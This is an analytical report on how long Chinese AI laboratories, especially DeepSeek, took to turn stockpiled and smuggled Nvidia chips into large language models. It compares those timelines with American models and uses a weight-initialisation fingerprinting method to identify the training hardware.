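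Some runs also slowed down over time. The chips and network worked normally, but parts of the software paused at irregular moments, for example to clear unused memory. The GPUs gradually fell out of step and spent more time waiting for one another. The engineers removed or rewrote the code responsible, and the slowdown stopped.

ByteDance could build these tools because it had run large clusters for years, though usually with many smaller jobs on each. A new laboratory with 10,000 GPUs would probably have lost more than a tenth of its time at first. Even if it lost half, a six-week run would have taken about 11 weeks.

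### ByteDance's Hopper clusters

By 2025 ByteDance was losing much less time to faults. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes two training runs on 9,600 Hopper GPUs: a three-month run for a dense model with more than 70 billion parameters, and a one-month run for a mixture-of-experts model with more than 200 billion. The cluster was making progress up to 97 percent of the time. At that rate, a three-month run loses less than three days, compared with nine days at 90 percent.

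The engineers got this result partly by not trying to find the exact cause of every fault. When a run freezes, the software compares what all the machines are doing and removes the whole group containing those that behave differently, even though most of that group is usually working properly. Spare servers that have already passed their tests take over. ByteDance had once needed more than an hour and a half to diagnose one freeze by hand, and over eight hours to find GPUs that were making silent calculation errors.

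People caused many of the interruptions. The mixture-of-experts run had 125 incidents in a month, about four a day, and 31 of them were deliberate restarts to change the code or data. The ordinary model had 175 incidents in three months, about two a day. Wan and colleagues explain that mixture-of-experts training needs more custom software, which speeds up training but causes more errors.

ByteDance began both runs with a basic version of this software and improved it along the way, which raised utilisation by a factor of 1.25 for the ordinary model and 1.58 for the mixture-of-experts model. If the speed rose steadily, starting with slower software lengthened the first run by about nine days and the second by five or six. Waiting several months to perfect the code would have delayed the models far more.

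A new kind of training can still make a well-run cluster inefficient. In *ByteScale*, Ge, Feng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on texts of up to 2 million tokens using 1,024 of ByteDance's GPUs. The existing software split even short texts across as many GPUs as the longest ones needed, so the chips spent most of their time exchanging data and used only about 10 percent of their main calculating units' capacity. New software raised this to about 40 percent. An experienced laboratory may therefore have to do more engineering when it changes what it trains, even on the same chips.

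None of this shows how long ByteDance took to turn its Hopper chips into frontier models. The GPUs used by Wan and colleagues had 80 GB of memory, so they could have been H800s or H100s, but the team did not report when the runs took place or which models they trained. If the GPUs were H800s, the cluster held about 8 percent of China's estimated legal purchases. Ge and colleagues did not disclose the type of GPU in their cluster of more than 12,000, citing business confidentiality.

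### Tencent, MiniMax, Moonshot, Alibaba and Baidu

Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, released in November 2024, is closer in size to DeepSeek-V3. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 389 billion parameters and uses 52 billion of them for each token, according to *Hunyuan-Large* (2024). Tencent had stockpiled H800s, but by 2024 it could also buy the H20, a slower Hopper chip that Nvidia began selling to China after the 2023 rule. It is unclear which chip Tencent used to train the model. If it used H20s, Hunyuan-Large is not evidence of how quickly Tencent used its stockpile.

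The same uncertainty applies to two later models from Chinese start-ups. MiniMax released MiniMax-01 (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2025) in January 2025, and Moonshot released Kimi K2 that July. Both could plausibly have been trained on H800s. The table shows what the conversion times would be if all three companies used H800s that entered China legally.

| Model | Release | Months since last legal H800 deliveries | Months since H800 launch |
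|---|---|---|---|
| Hunyuan-Large | November 2024 | 13 | 20 |
| MiniMax-01 | January 2025 | 15 | 22 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 21 | 28 |

Tencent's figure probably includes a long development period, since the company was already preparing a mixture-of-experts model a year earlier. Tencent had large chip reserves, so a shortage is unlikely to explain the whole year. It may have spent part of that time on versions of the model for its own products.

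Alibaba and Baidu were also major buyers, but their purchases are hard to connect with particular models. Alibaba had released Qwen models with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters by October 2023, when Wei and colleagues compared them with Skywork-13B. The models therefore came out within a year of the A800's launch, but the timing alone does not show that Alibaba trained them on A800s.

Baidu had experience with very large models before the A100 ban. Its ERNIE Titan 3.0 had 260 billion parameters and was the largest Chinese language model of its kind at the time. Zeng and colleagues found that GLM-130B did better on Chinese tests with half as many parameters. Estimating the conversion time for either company would require knowing which cluster trained a model and when that cluster's chips arrived, but the reported orders cover purchases by the whole company.

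### Why the A800 models came sooner

The small A800 models came out within a year of the chips, while the larger models that used or may have used H800s took one to two years. This pattern is weak evidence because there are only three complete cases besides DeepSeek's. The cases also leave out laboratories that bought chips but never finished a model, since they had nothing to publish.

Part of the pattern follows from the dates alone. Nvidia launched the A800 in November 2022, so a model released in October 2023 cannot have taken more than 11 months. Legal H800 deliveries stopped in October 2023, so a model released in November 2024 must have taken at least a year. Two laboratories that released models in the same month would get the same ranges, even if one was much faster than the other.

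The comparison also depends on which DeepSeek model is used, because the interval for V2, 7 to 14 months, overlaps with those of the A800 cases and the interval for V3 does not.

Model size explains some of the difference, mostly in combination with cluster size. V3's pre-training needed about 13 times as much arithmetic as Skywork-13B's. The V3 run would have taken about 17 months on Kunlun's 512 A800s, but DeepSeek finished it in 54 days on 2,048 faster chips. A laboratory therefore needs a larger cluster to train a frontier model, but with one, the main run takes weeks.

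Large models can also be built quickly. GLM-130B uses 130 billion parameters for every token, three and a half times as many as V3, and the researchers released it 100 days after they got the cluster. They kept the run short by training on only 400 billion tokens, or about three per parameter, whereas Baichuan trained its 13-billion-parameter model on about 200 per parameter. A frontier model needs much more data and a better design, and both take time to prepare.

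Larger clusters do not seem to have caused long delays. ByteDance's cluster had 16 times as many GPUs as the one used for GLM-130B, and ran at a higher utilisation. The engineering work beforehand took the most effort, and ByteDance had spread it over several years and several generations of clusters.

Experience probably mattered more for GLM-130B than for the models of 2023. The Tsinghua team had already built a 10-billion-parameter model and helped build a much larger mixture-of-experts model, but it still needed four months of trials. In December 2021 it found little public information on how other laboratories trained models the size of GLM-130B. Baichuan and Kunlun trained models a tenth as large, when much more information about training methods was public.

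LLaMA gave Kunlun and 01.AI, like DeepSeek, a design they could copy. It came out in February 2023, about when the first large batches of A800s probably reached China. Baichuan 2 followed seven months later and Skywork-13B eight. Because the chips and the design became available at nearly the same time, we can't tell from the release dates which of the two these laboratories had been waiting for.

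## Were the models really trained on the stockpiled chips?

The conversion times for V3 and the other models are based on the assumption that laboratories used chips that entered China legally before the cut-offs. If DeepSeek had trained V3 on H100s that it acquired in April 2024, the conversion time would be eight months, not 14 to 21. A laboratory that rented chips abroad may not have waited for a delivery.

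It is safe to assume that developers trained the models of 2022 and 2023 on stockpiled chips, since there was little reason to smuggle chips at the time. The same is probably true of V3. The evidence is much weaker for most models released after V3.

### How often developers name their chips

Most of the evidence comes from developers, and many disclose nothing. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) examined the documentation of the roughly 4,000 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models for anyone to use. For more than 40 percent of these models, it found no sign of which company's chips the developer had used for training. Disclosure is no better for closed models, which developers keep to themselves. Epoch AI lists training hardware for only 38 percent of the closed models in its database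 of notable models.

Even when there is some sign of which hardware a developer used, it often isn't specific enough to date the chips. Ríos and colleagues counted a mention of CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, as strong evidence of Nvidia hardware, but CUDA runs on both an A800 bought in 2023 and a smuggled H100. DeepSeek, Baichuan and Kunlun disclosed far more than most developers by naming the exact chip.

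### Traces of a model's starting values

Since November 2026, outsiders have been able to check some of these disclosures against the models. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, published the method in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. Blackwell is Nvidia's chip generation after Hopper, and exporting its main training chips to China requires a US licence.

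Before training starts, software fills a model with random-looking numbers. It calculates them from a single number called the seed, so the same seed on the same type of chip always produces the same values. The GPU divides this work among many parallel threads. Each thread produces its own sequence of numbers, and the GPU assigns positions in the model to the threads in rotation.

On an imaginary chip with three threads, the threads put their first numbers in positions 1, 2 and 3, and then the first thread puts its second number in position 4. On a chip with four threads, the fourth thread puts its first number in position 4. The same seed therefore gives a different arrangement of numbers on each chip.

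Real chips have far more threads. According to *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* (Owen, 2026), PyTorch, a widely used program for training models, uses 2,048 threads per processor core when it fills a large enough block of numbers.

| Chips | Generation | Processor cores | Threads |
|---|---|---|---|
| H800, H100 (server version), H200 | Hopper | 132 | 270,336 |
| B200, B300 | Blackwell | 148 | 303,104 |
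| GB200, GB300 | Blackwell | 152 | 311,296 |

Training changes most of the starting values, but some survive almost intact. For example, a model stores a row of numbers for each token in its vocabulary, and that row hardly changes if the token never appears in the training text. Many other values keep a faint statistical relationship to where they started. *SeedPrints*, a 2026 conference paper, also identifies models by the lasting effects of their random starting values, but it looks for those effects in the models' predictions.

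DePue's team searched for the seed and thread count that best reproduced the surviving traces in each model. They then tested that combination on values they had left out of the search.

Unemployment Labs searched about 6 trillion combinations, so some would fit fairly well by luck. It measured each fit in sigma, the number of standard deviations from the average result. The best lucky match should reach about 8 sigma. Six Chinese models were found to match Blackwell, and the strongest evidence for each ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma, while the weakest individual test reached 20.

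*Шесть нейросетей выдали тайну, которую их разработчики предпочли не раскрывать* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the team also repeated the process on real chips for two of the models. A B300 reproduced 461 of 469 selected rows from DeepSeek-V4-Flash almost perfectly, 445 of them to the last bit. An H100 could not reproduce them. For Moonshot's Kimi K3, a GB200 reproduced all 13 surviving rows.

The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had publicly named their hardware. This is good evidence that it identifies a chip's generation, but it would not detect a developer who used H100s and claimed to have used H800s, because both chips leave the same pattern.

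### When four laboratories changed to Blackwell

| Laboratory | Last model matching Hopper | First model matching Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | DeepSeek-V4-Flash and V4-Pro (April 2026) |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M2.7 (April 2026) | MiniMax-M3 (June 2026) |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash (August 2026) | Ling-3.1-flash (October 2026) |

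The sixth Blackwell model, Kimi K3.1-Pro, has the same seed as K3 and may be K3 with more post-training. Moonshot also moved to Blackwell less abruptly than the table suggests. Six weeks before K3, it released Kimi K2.7-Code, which uses the Hopper-era weights but has a small part that matches Blackwell.

DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 both match Nvidia's Hopper architecture, as expected if their developers used H800s, which are Hopper chips. Moonshot has said it used H800s for K2, which is stronger evidence that K2 was trained on stockpiled chips than its release date alone.

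For newer models, a Hopper match is weaker evidence that the developer used stockpiled chips. The latest models from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun that DePue's team could read all match Hopper. But the United States has allowed some H200 sales to China since December 2025, and training on those chips or on smuggled H100s would leave the same pattern.

The match also identifies only the chip that created the starting values. Normally the same job creates them and begins training, but a laboratory could start a model on one cluster and continue on another. DeepSeek may have done something like this with V4. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) cites a Reuters report that DeepSeek used Huawei chips for some of V4's training. Liang said in a leaked investor call that DeepSeek had been allocated about 16,000 of them. Cunningham concludes that these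 chips could have handled much of the post-training, but finds no proof that DeepSeek used them for pre-training.

Chinese laboratories are unlikely to have trained their 2024 models on domestic chips instead of Nvidia's. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026) concludes that the laboratories often use domestic chips to run models but rarely to pre-train large ones.

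AMD's MI300X chip can produce the Blackwell pattern if its owner limits it to 148 or 152 cores. The team ruled this out for V4-Flash by checking 377 values that the two companies' chips calculate slightly differently. Of these, 363 matched Nvidia's results and none matched AMD's. The test was inconclusive for the other five models, but to produce the pattern on AMD chips, a laboratory would have had to configure a whole cluster in this unusual way.

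DePue's estimates of cluster size are much less certain. They go from about 500 Blackwell GPUs for MiniMax-M3 to as many as 3,000 for Kimi K3, though the full range for K3 is 1,000 to 8,000. The same calculation for V3 gives 2,000 to 2,500 Hopper chips, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed. This makes DeepSeek's figure plausible but doesn't show which Hopper chip the company used.

### What chips did DeepSeek have?

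Patel and colleagues estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Hopper chips, including about 10,000 H100s and 10,000 H800s. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, about 30,000 of the 50,000 were H20s, which DeepSeek could still buy legally. *DeepSeek's leaked investor call* (Beliūnas, 2026) reports that Liang gave investors a lower figure of 20,000 GPUs in July 2026. The two totals are 18 months apart and may not count the same chips.

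US officials told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100s, acquired after the export controls began. According to CTV News, Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, not H100s. Neither side published evidence, and Nvidia had a commercial interest in denying that banned chips were reaching China.

The officials' claims about DeepSeek deserve some weight because evidence has since supported a later claim. In February 2026, Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) quoted an official as saying that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwell chips and would probably remove the technical signs of it. Nine months later, DePue's team found Blackwell traces in V4. This does not confirm the earlier claim about H100s, and DeepSeek could have owned H100s without training V3 on them.

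In September 2025, DeepSeek acknowledged that it owned A100s and had used them to prepare R1 experiments with a smaller model. CTV News called this DeepSeek's first acknowledgement, although two of its papers from January 2024 had already described an A100 cluster. The acknowledgement shows that DeepSeek was still using the older chips for research. DeepSeek probably also used them to develop V3, so the H800s may not fully explain how quickly V3 appeared.

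DeepSeek's statement that it trained V3 on H800s is not enough to show that it did, because the company would have had good reason to hide any use of H100s. As CSIS points out, Nvidia could never legally sell H100s to China, so disclosing their use would have meant admitting to a violation of US law.

V3's design provides some independent evidence of which chips it was trained on. CSIS cites the analyst Ben Thompson's argument that many of DeepSeek's techniques make sense mainly for chips with slow links. Most of these techniques would also help on H100s, but DeepSeek's decision to avoid tensor parallelism is hard to explain if the whole cluster had full-speed links.

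Nvidia's internal records also describe V3 as trained on H800s. A US congressman quoted the records in a January 2026 letter, covered in *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military* (2026). The GPU-hours in the records are identical to those in DeepSeek's paper, so Nvidia may have copied them. But the records also show that Nvidia staff helped DeepSeek train more efficiently, and those staff would probably have known which chip it was using.

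The timing also supports the claim that V3 was trained on H800s. DeepSeek described an H800 cluster in January 2024, almost a year before it released V3. If it had about 10,000 H800s, it had almost five times as many as V3's main training run required. Any H100s may still have helped indirectly, by taking over experiments or serving users while the H800s trained V3.

### How many chips were smuggled, and when?

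The Information, cited by CSIS, reported that there was effectively no demand for large-scale smuggling while Chinese companies could buy A800s and H800s. Those legal chips were good enough. Demand for large-scale smuggling emerged after October 2023.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in computing power equal to 660,000 H100s, about a third of China's total. The 90 percent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

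The estimate combines two methods. In the first, the researchers added up the chips that prosecutors or journalists alleged had gone missing or been diverted, which came to the equivalent of almost 300,000 H100s. They then adjusted for false allegations, chips that never reached China and cases that nobody detected. They assumed that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, but considered anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible. This gave a central estimate of 530,000. In the second, they multiplied the number of sellers in China by the amount each sells, which gave 700,000.

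Other estimates also point to large-scale smuggling. In April 2025, a ChinaTalk analyst estimated that 452,000 H100 equivalents would be smuggled by the end of that year. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) reports that China recorded importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) puts the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips. If an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 1.5 gigawatts would power about a million of them.

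Only chips that arrived before a model's training matter for its conversion time. Epoch AI estimates that 159,000 H100 equivalents (range 64,000 to 419,000) entered China in 2024, about 41 percent of them in the first half of the year. That makes about 65,000 by mid-2024, shortly before V3's main training run probably began. The legal stockpile was about 217,000, more than three times as large.

These totals make a legal source more likely for a typical cluster in 2024, but they don't show where V3's chips came from, because it needed only 2,048. By the end of 2025 the balance had reversed, with about three times as much smuggled computing power as the stockpile had held. The stockpile is therefore no longer the obvious source for a model trained in 2026.

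### Rented chips and borrowed answers

Chinese laboratories can also rent chips in other countries. Grunewald explains in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026) that this has generally been legal if neither the chips' owner nor its parent company is headquartered in China. OECD's *Chinese AI Firms Evade US Chip Ban by Training Models Abroad* (2025) describes Chinese engineers who took their training data to Malaysia and rented Nvidia servers there. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely used chips together probably made up almost half of China's AI computing power by November 2026.

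Moonshot may have used rented chips in China and abroad. A White House adviser said in 2026 that the company had gained access to advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand, according to China Money Network's *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026). Financing documents also describe Moonshot renting banned Nvidia servers inside China, although the company disputes the documents.

V3 is less likely to have been trained on rented chips, because Patel and colleagues report that DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres. For a laboratory that does rent, the date the chips entered China is the wrong starting point for measuring how quickly it turned them into a model. For example, even if Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on H800s that entered China in 2023, another company could have owned them for the first year or more.

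Distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, raises a different problem. Patel and colleagues write that some of DeepSeek's training data seems to have come from OpenAI's models. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all complained about Chinese start-ups distilling their models, according to The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release*.

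Distillation can shorten the time between chip delivery and model release, because a laboratory with a stronger model to learn from needs less time to write good examples for post-training. If V3 benefited from distillation, a laboratory with the same chips but no stronger model to learn from might have taken longer.

Another model's output cannot have replaced most of V3's pre-training data. Even at a hypothetical price of $1 per million tokens, 14.8 trillion tokens of it would have cost almost $15 million, more than twice what DeepSeek estimated for the entire training run.

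### How firm is the link for each model?

| Model | Evidence about the chips | Link to legally imported chips |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-130B | Developers named A100s and finished training before the ban | Very strong |
| Baichuan 2 and Skywork-13B | Developers named A800s and finished training while sales were legal | Very strong |
| DeepSeek-Coder | DeepSeek named A100s and H800s; released ten days after the cut-off | Strong, but the split between the chips is unknown |
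| DeepSeek-V2 | DeepSeek named H800s; released seven months after the cut-off | Strong |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek and Nvidia named H800s; starting values match Hopper | Fairly strong |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot named H800s; starting values match Hopper | Fairly strong for the chips, weak for when Moonshot got them |
| MiniMax-01 | MiniMax's models match Hopper until April 2026 | Weak |
| Hunyuan-Large | Chip unknown; Tencent had H800s but could also buy H20s | Weak |

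The ratings for GLM-130B and the two A800 models depend very little on trusting the developers. The Tsinghua team trained GLM-130B before the first ban. By 2023 the A100 and H100 were banned, but Baichuan and Kunlun could still legally buy A800s, which were good enough that the companies had little reason to use smuggled chips.

The main remaining doubt about V3 is whether DeepSeek trained it partly on H100s acquired in 2024. If it did, 14 to 21 months overstates how long DeepSeek needed after getting its chips. This error is less likely for V2, which came out in May 2024, when far fewer smuggled chips had reached China. V2's interval of 7 to 14 months is therefore a safer measure of how soon a laboratory could train a large model on H800s, although V2 was not a frontier model.

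## Were laboratories with free access to chips any faster?

DeepSeek-V3 took 14 to 21 months, which would suggest a Chinese difficulty only if laboratories that could buy any chip were faster. It can be compared with three American models, OpenAI's GPT-4, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3. Grok 3 came out six to seven and a half months after the first chips reached xAI's new data centre, about half the low estimate for V3. Meta was probably faster than DeepSeek too, while OpenAI may have been slower. Most of xAI's lead disappears once the comparison accounts for how much experience each team had when its chips arrived.

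### GPT-4: two years of preparation

When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023, it wrote that it had spent two years rebuilding its training software and designing a supercomputer with Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. About a year before the announcement, it trained GPT-3.5 as a first test of the system. It found and fixed some bugs, and the GPT-4 run was then unusually stable.

OpenAI has not said which chips it used to train GPT-4. TechSpot, citing Bloomberg, reports that OpenAI trained ChatGPT on a Microsoft supercomputer with tens of thousands of A100s. The first ChatGPT was a version of GPT-3.5, but OpenAI probably trained GPT-4 on A100s as well.

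OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, according to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). If the main run followed the GPT-3.5 test, it took at most about five months. Outsiders have estimated that training GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which 20,000 A100s could perform in about three months at 40 percent utilisation.

OpenAI then held the finished model for seven months before releasing it. It had more than 50 outside experts look for dangerous behaviour and spent six months making the model more accurate and better at refusing harmful requests. This delay had nothing to do with the chips, but it was as long as the gap between DeepSeek-V2 and V3.

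OpenAI was also an experienced buyer. It had trained GPT-3 on an earlier Microsoft machine with 10,000 V100s, according to *Microsoft supercomputers*, a collection of the company's public statements.

### Llama 3.1 405B: a familiar design on a new cluster

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B on 23 July 2024. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the company's paper on the model, reports that it trained on up to 16,384 H100s, two-thirds of a larger cluster. The length of the run follows from the 30.84 million GPU-hours listed in *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023):

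30,840,000 ÷ 16,384 ≈ 1,882 hours ≈ 78 days

Meta's own figures give a similar result. At the reported speed of 400 trillion operations per second per chip, the model's 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take 67 days, or 74 if the cluster made progress 90 percent of the time. The run took longer if Meta used only 8,192 chips for part of it, a configuration listed in the paper.

On 12 March 2024, Meta (2024) described two clusters of 24,576 H100s each and wrote that it was training Llama 3 on the one with an Ethernet network. The smaller Llama 3 models used a different type of network, so the model in training must have been the 405B. If its training run lasted 78 days, it began between late December and 12 March, four to seven months before the model's release.

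Meta has not published when its H100s arrived. Nvidia announced in March 2023 that its H100 servers were in full production, as Guru3D reported, so Meta is unlikely to have had thousands of them before then. The time from delivery to release was therefore between 4 and about 16 months.

Meta's engineers had trouble with the new clusters even though their chips had full-speed links. Small clusters reached more than 90 percent of the expected network speed immediately, but large ones varied between 10 and 90 percent. The engineers fixed this by changing how their software assigned jobs to servers and routed traffic. They also cut the startup time for large jobs from as much as several hours to minutes. ByteDance had to solve the same problem of slow starts on its Ampere cluster.

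Hardware faults were frequent too. Meta counted 466 interruptions over 54 days of the run, more than eight a day. Software handled nearly all of them, and engineers had to intervene substantially only three times.

Llama's utilisation was between 38 and 43 percent, about the same as V3's 38.9 percent. This is further evidence that slow links delayed DeepSeek by a few weeks at most, though the figures are only roughly comparable because V3 used 8-bit arithmetic and a mixture-of-experts design.

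Meta needed less research on its model's design than DeepSeek did. It kept the design close to Llama 2's and rejected a mixture-of-experts model to keep training stable. It relied instead on better data and almost 12 times as much training compute as DeepSeek later used for V3. The two models scored almost the same on the MMLU knowledge test, so DeepSeek's extra research seems to have greatly reduced the hardware it needed.

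### Grok 3: seven months from the first racks

xAI built its Colossus cluster in a disused factory in Memphis, Tennessee. On 2 September 2024, Musk announced that its 100,000 H100s were online, 122 days after the work began, according to Fortune (2024). That puts the start in early May, although Fortune reports that xAI chose the site only in June.

Nvidia (2024) stated that training began 19 days after the first rack of servers arrived, but gave neither date. Musk had said that the cluster went live on 22 July. Data Center Dynamics doubted that training had started by then, because engineers would still have to find faults and tune the system. It cited SemiAnalysis's estimate that only about 32,000 of the GPUs were in place. If training began between 22 July and the start of September, the first racks arrived between early July and mid-August.

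xAI launched Grok 3 on 17 February 2025, as SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk's xAI unveils Grok-3 with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2025) reported. It had finished pre-training in early January, according to *Some Grok 3 Launch Highlights*, one viewer's notes on the launch event. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) describes the launch version as a preview that was still in training, so xAI released it earlier in the process than OpenAI released GPT-4.

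At 35 percent utilisation, Colossus could have done all of V3's pre-training arithmetic in a little over a day. Yet xAI took more than five months to get from the finished cluster to Grok 3, because it used the extra chips to train a bigger model, which took 10 to 15 times as much computing as Grok 2. xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* says the company also doubled the cluster to 200,000 GPUs in another 92 days.

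xAI had already trained Grok 2 on about 8,000 GPUs, according to R&D World, and in July 2024 it was renting about 16,000 H100s from Oracle, according to Data Center Dynamics. Its researchers could prepare data and test designs on the rented chips while builders worked on Colossus. Without those chips, xAI would have had to do some of that work after Colossus opened.

### The four models on the same clocks

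| Time to release from | GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 405B | Grok 3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip launch | 34 months | 28 months | 35 months | 21 months |
| Delivery | 12 to 34 months | 4 to 16 months | 6 to 7½ months | 14 to 21 months |
| Working cluster | at least 12 months | at least 4 months | 5½ to 7 months | at least 11 months |
| Start of main run | 7 to 12 months | 4 to 7 months | up to 7 months | 2 to 6 months |

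The delivery row has wide ranges because only xAI's partners published anything close to an arrival date. The chips for GPT-4 could have arrived at any time between the A100's launch and the GPT-3.5 test. The last row assumes that DeepSeek gathered all of V3's data before the main run.

DeepSeek was at least as quick as the other laboratories once the main run began. It took longer to get from receiving the chips to starting that run, the stage where differences in experience matter most.

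| Model | GPUs in the main run | Training compute | Earlier models when the chips arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Probably tens of thousands of A100s | About 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP (outside estimate) | GPT-3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Up to 16,384 H100s | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | LLaMA, possibly Llama 2 |
| Grok 3 | Up to 100,000 H100s at first | 10 to 15 times Grok 2 | Grok 1 and Grok 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2,048 H800s | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | None released |

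DeepSeek had not yet released a language model when Nvidia stopped delivering H800s, so V3's interval includes the months the team spent building its first models. The American companies had done that work before their intervals began.

The closest American match to V3 in cluster size is Meta's first LLaMA. Meta trained the largest version on 2,048 A100s in 21 days, using about a sixth of V3's training compute, and released it in February 2023. Meta had first described its cluster of 16,000 A100s in 2022, but that description does not show when the chips were delivered, so LLaMA cannot provide a better conversion time.

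### From a chip's launch to the first models

Launch dates are public, so they allow a broader comparison than delivery dates do. For each type of chip, Epoch AI counts the notable models trained on it, meaning models that were highly cited or advanced the state of the art.

| | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | May 2020 | March 2022 |
| First notable model | About April 2021 (11 months) | About November 2023 (20 months) |
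| Tenth notable model | About November 2021 (18 months) | About September 2024 (30 months) |

Developers took about as long to use the H100 as the A100, counting from March 2023, when Nvidia's H100 servers reached full production. The first notable model took 8 months and the tenth took 18. Developers seem to have taken much longer if the count starts at the H100's launch, a year earlier.

Nvidia launched the H800 in the same month, so the two chips can be compared directly. DeepSeek-Coder, trained partly on H800s, came out in November 2023, the same month as the first notable H100 model in Epoch AI's count. Larger models took longer on both chips. Counting from March 2023, DeepSeek-V2 took 14 months, Llama 3.1 405B took 16, DeepSeek-V3 took 21 and Grok 3 took 23.

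These intervals show no general delay among Chinese laboratories in using Hopper chips. They are less useful for judging how fast any one laboratory worked, since xAI, for example, received the chips for Colossus more than a year after H100 servers became available. Epoch AI's count may also miss early models whose developers did not name their hardware, and many of the models it includes are small.

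### How much of V3's time is left to explain?

DeepSeek took between 6½ and 15 months longer than xAI to get from chip delivery to a frontier model. Much of the difference was the time a new team needs to build up to one. xAI and DeepSeek both released their first language models, Grok 1 and DeepSeek-Coder, in November 2023. xAI then took 15 months to reach Grok 3 and DeepSeek took nearly 14 to reach V3, so DeepSeek was no slower when measured from first release.

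This comparison favours DeepSeek, because Grok 3 was a better model. On the GPQA science test, xAI reports 75.4 percent for Grok 3 without extended reasoning and 59.1 percent for V3. xAI may have come close to V3's level with Grok 2, released in August 2024, nine months after Grok 1. If Grok 2 is the right match, DeepSeek was about five months slower.

Zero to about five of V3's 14 to 21 months therefore remain unexplained. DeepSeek's smaller cluster could explain part of this gap, because it lengthened the main run by almost seven weeks and may have left fewer chips for experiments. Writing software for slow links could explain more of it. xAI may also have had more people or made better decisions.

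Three American cases cannot show which explanation is right. The possible delivery dates for GPT-4's chips span almost two years, and those for Llama's span a year. xAI is in the comparison partly because it was famous for building quickly, and both xAI and Nvidia had a commercial interest in advertising its speed. The comparison also omits laboratories that bought thousands of H100s and never produced a strong model.

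The American companies had more chips, faster links and more experience than DeepSeek, and they trained larger models. To separate the effects of these differences, researchers would need an American laboratory that built a frontier model on about 2,000 GPUs, or a Chinese laboratory that disclosed how it built one on 16,000. DeepSeek also started later than OpenAI and could learn from published research, which probably hid some of the effect of its weaker hardware.

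### How long a stockpile stays useful

A slow conversion matters less if the chips remain useful for years. Epoch AI measured the time from a chip's launch to the release of the last known frontier model trained on it, defining a frontier model as one of the ten largest by training compute when it came out. The median was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years, for the five designs from the V100 onwards that had dropped out of frontier training. For seven older designs, the median was 2.6 years.

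These figures measure last use, not first use, so they cannot be compared with a conversion time. A chip with a frontier life of 3.9 years may have produced its first large model after one year or after three. The study also excludes chip designs that developers had used for a frontier model in the previous seven months, because developers may use them again.

A stockpiled chip's frontier life is counted from the launch of its design, not from its delivery. If the A100 followed the median, its frontier life ended around April 2024, only 20 months after the last legal deliveries to China. The Hopper generation's frontier life would have ended around February 2026, 28 months after the last H800 deliveries. V3 came out halfway through those 28 months.

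The date when Hopper chips drop out of frontier training is uncertain by more than two years. It would be mid-2024, before DeepSeek released V3, if the chips have a life of 2.3 years, and September 2026 if they have a life of 4.5 years. They were certainly still in use in February 2025, when xAI launched Grok 3.

Epoch AI's definition may also understate how long a stockpile can produce competitive models. V3 may not have been among the ten models trained with the most compute at the time, even though its test scores made it a frontier model. Chips that are too slow for the largest runs can still support research, as DeepSeek's A100s did for R1 more than four years after the A100 launched.

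## Do the models of 2024 show that the export controls failed?

DeepSeek-V3 shows that the 2022 rule did not stop a Chinese laboratory from training a near-frontier model. It is much weaker evidence about the 2023 rule, because DeepSeek probably had V3's chips before that rule began. Defenders of the controls expected Chinese models to fall further behind as those chips aged. Most measurements show no clear widening of the gap by late 2026. But by then Chinese laboratories had so many newer chips that nobody can tell what the 2023 rule would have done on its own.

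### How close V3 came to the frontier

V3 roughly matched American chatbots that were six or seven months older. SemiAnalysis averaged scores from four tests, with 100 as the best result of the period on each test. V3 got 94.1 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024, got 95.5. Gregory Allen's report for CSIS likewise compares DeepSeek's models with the best American ones of mid-2024.

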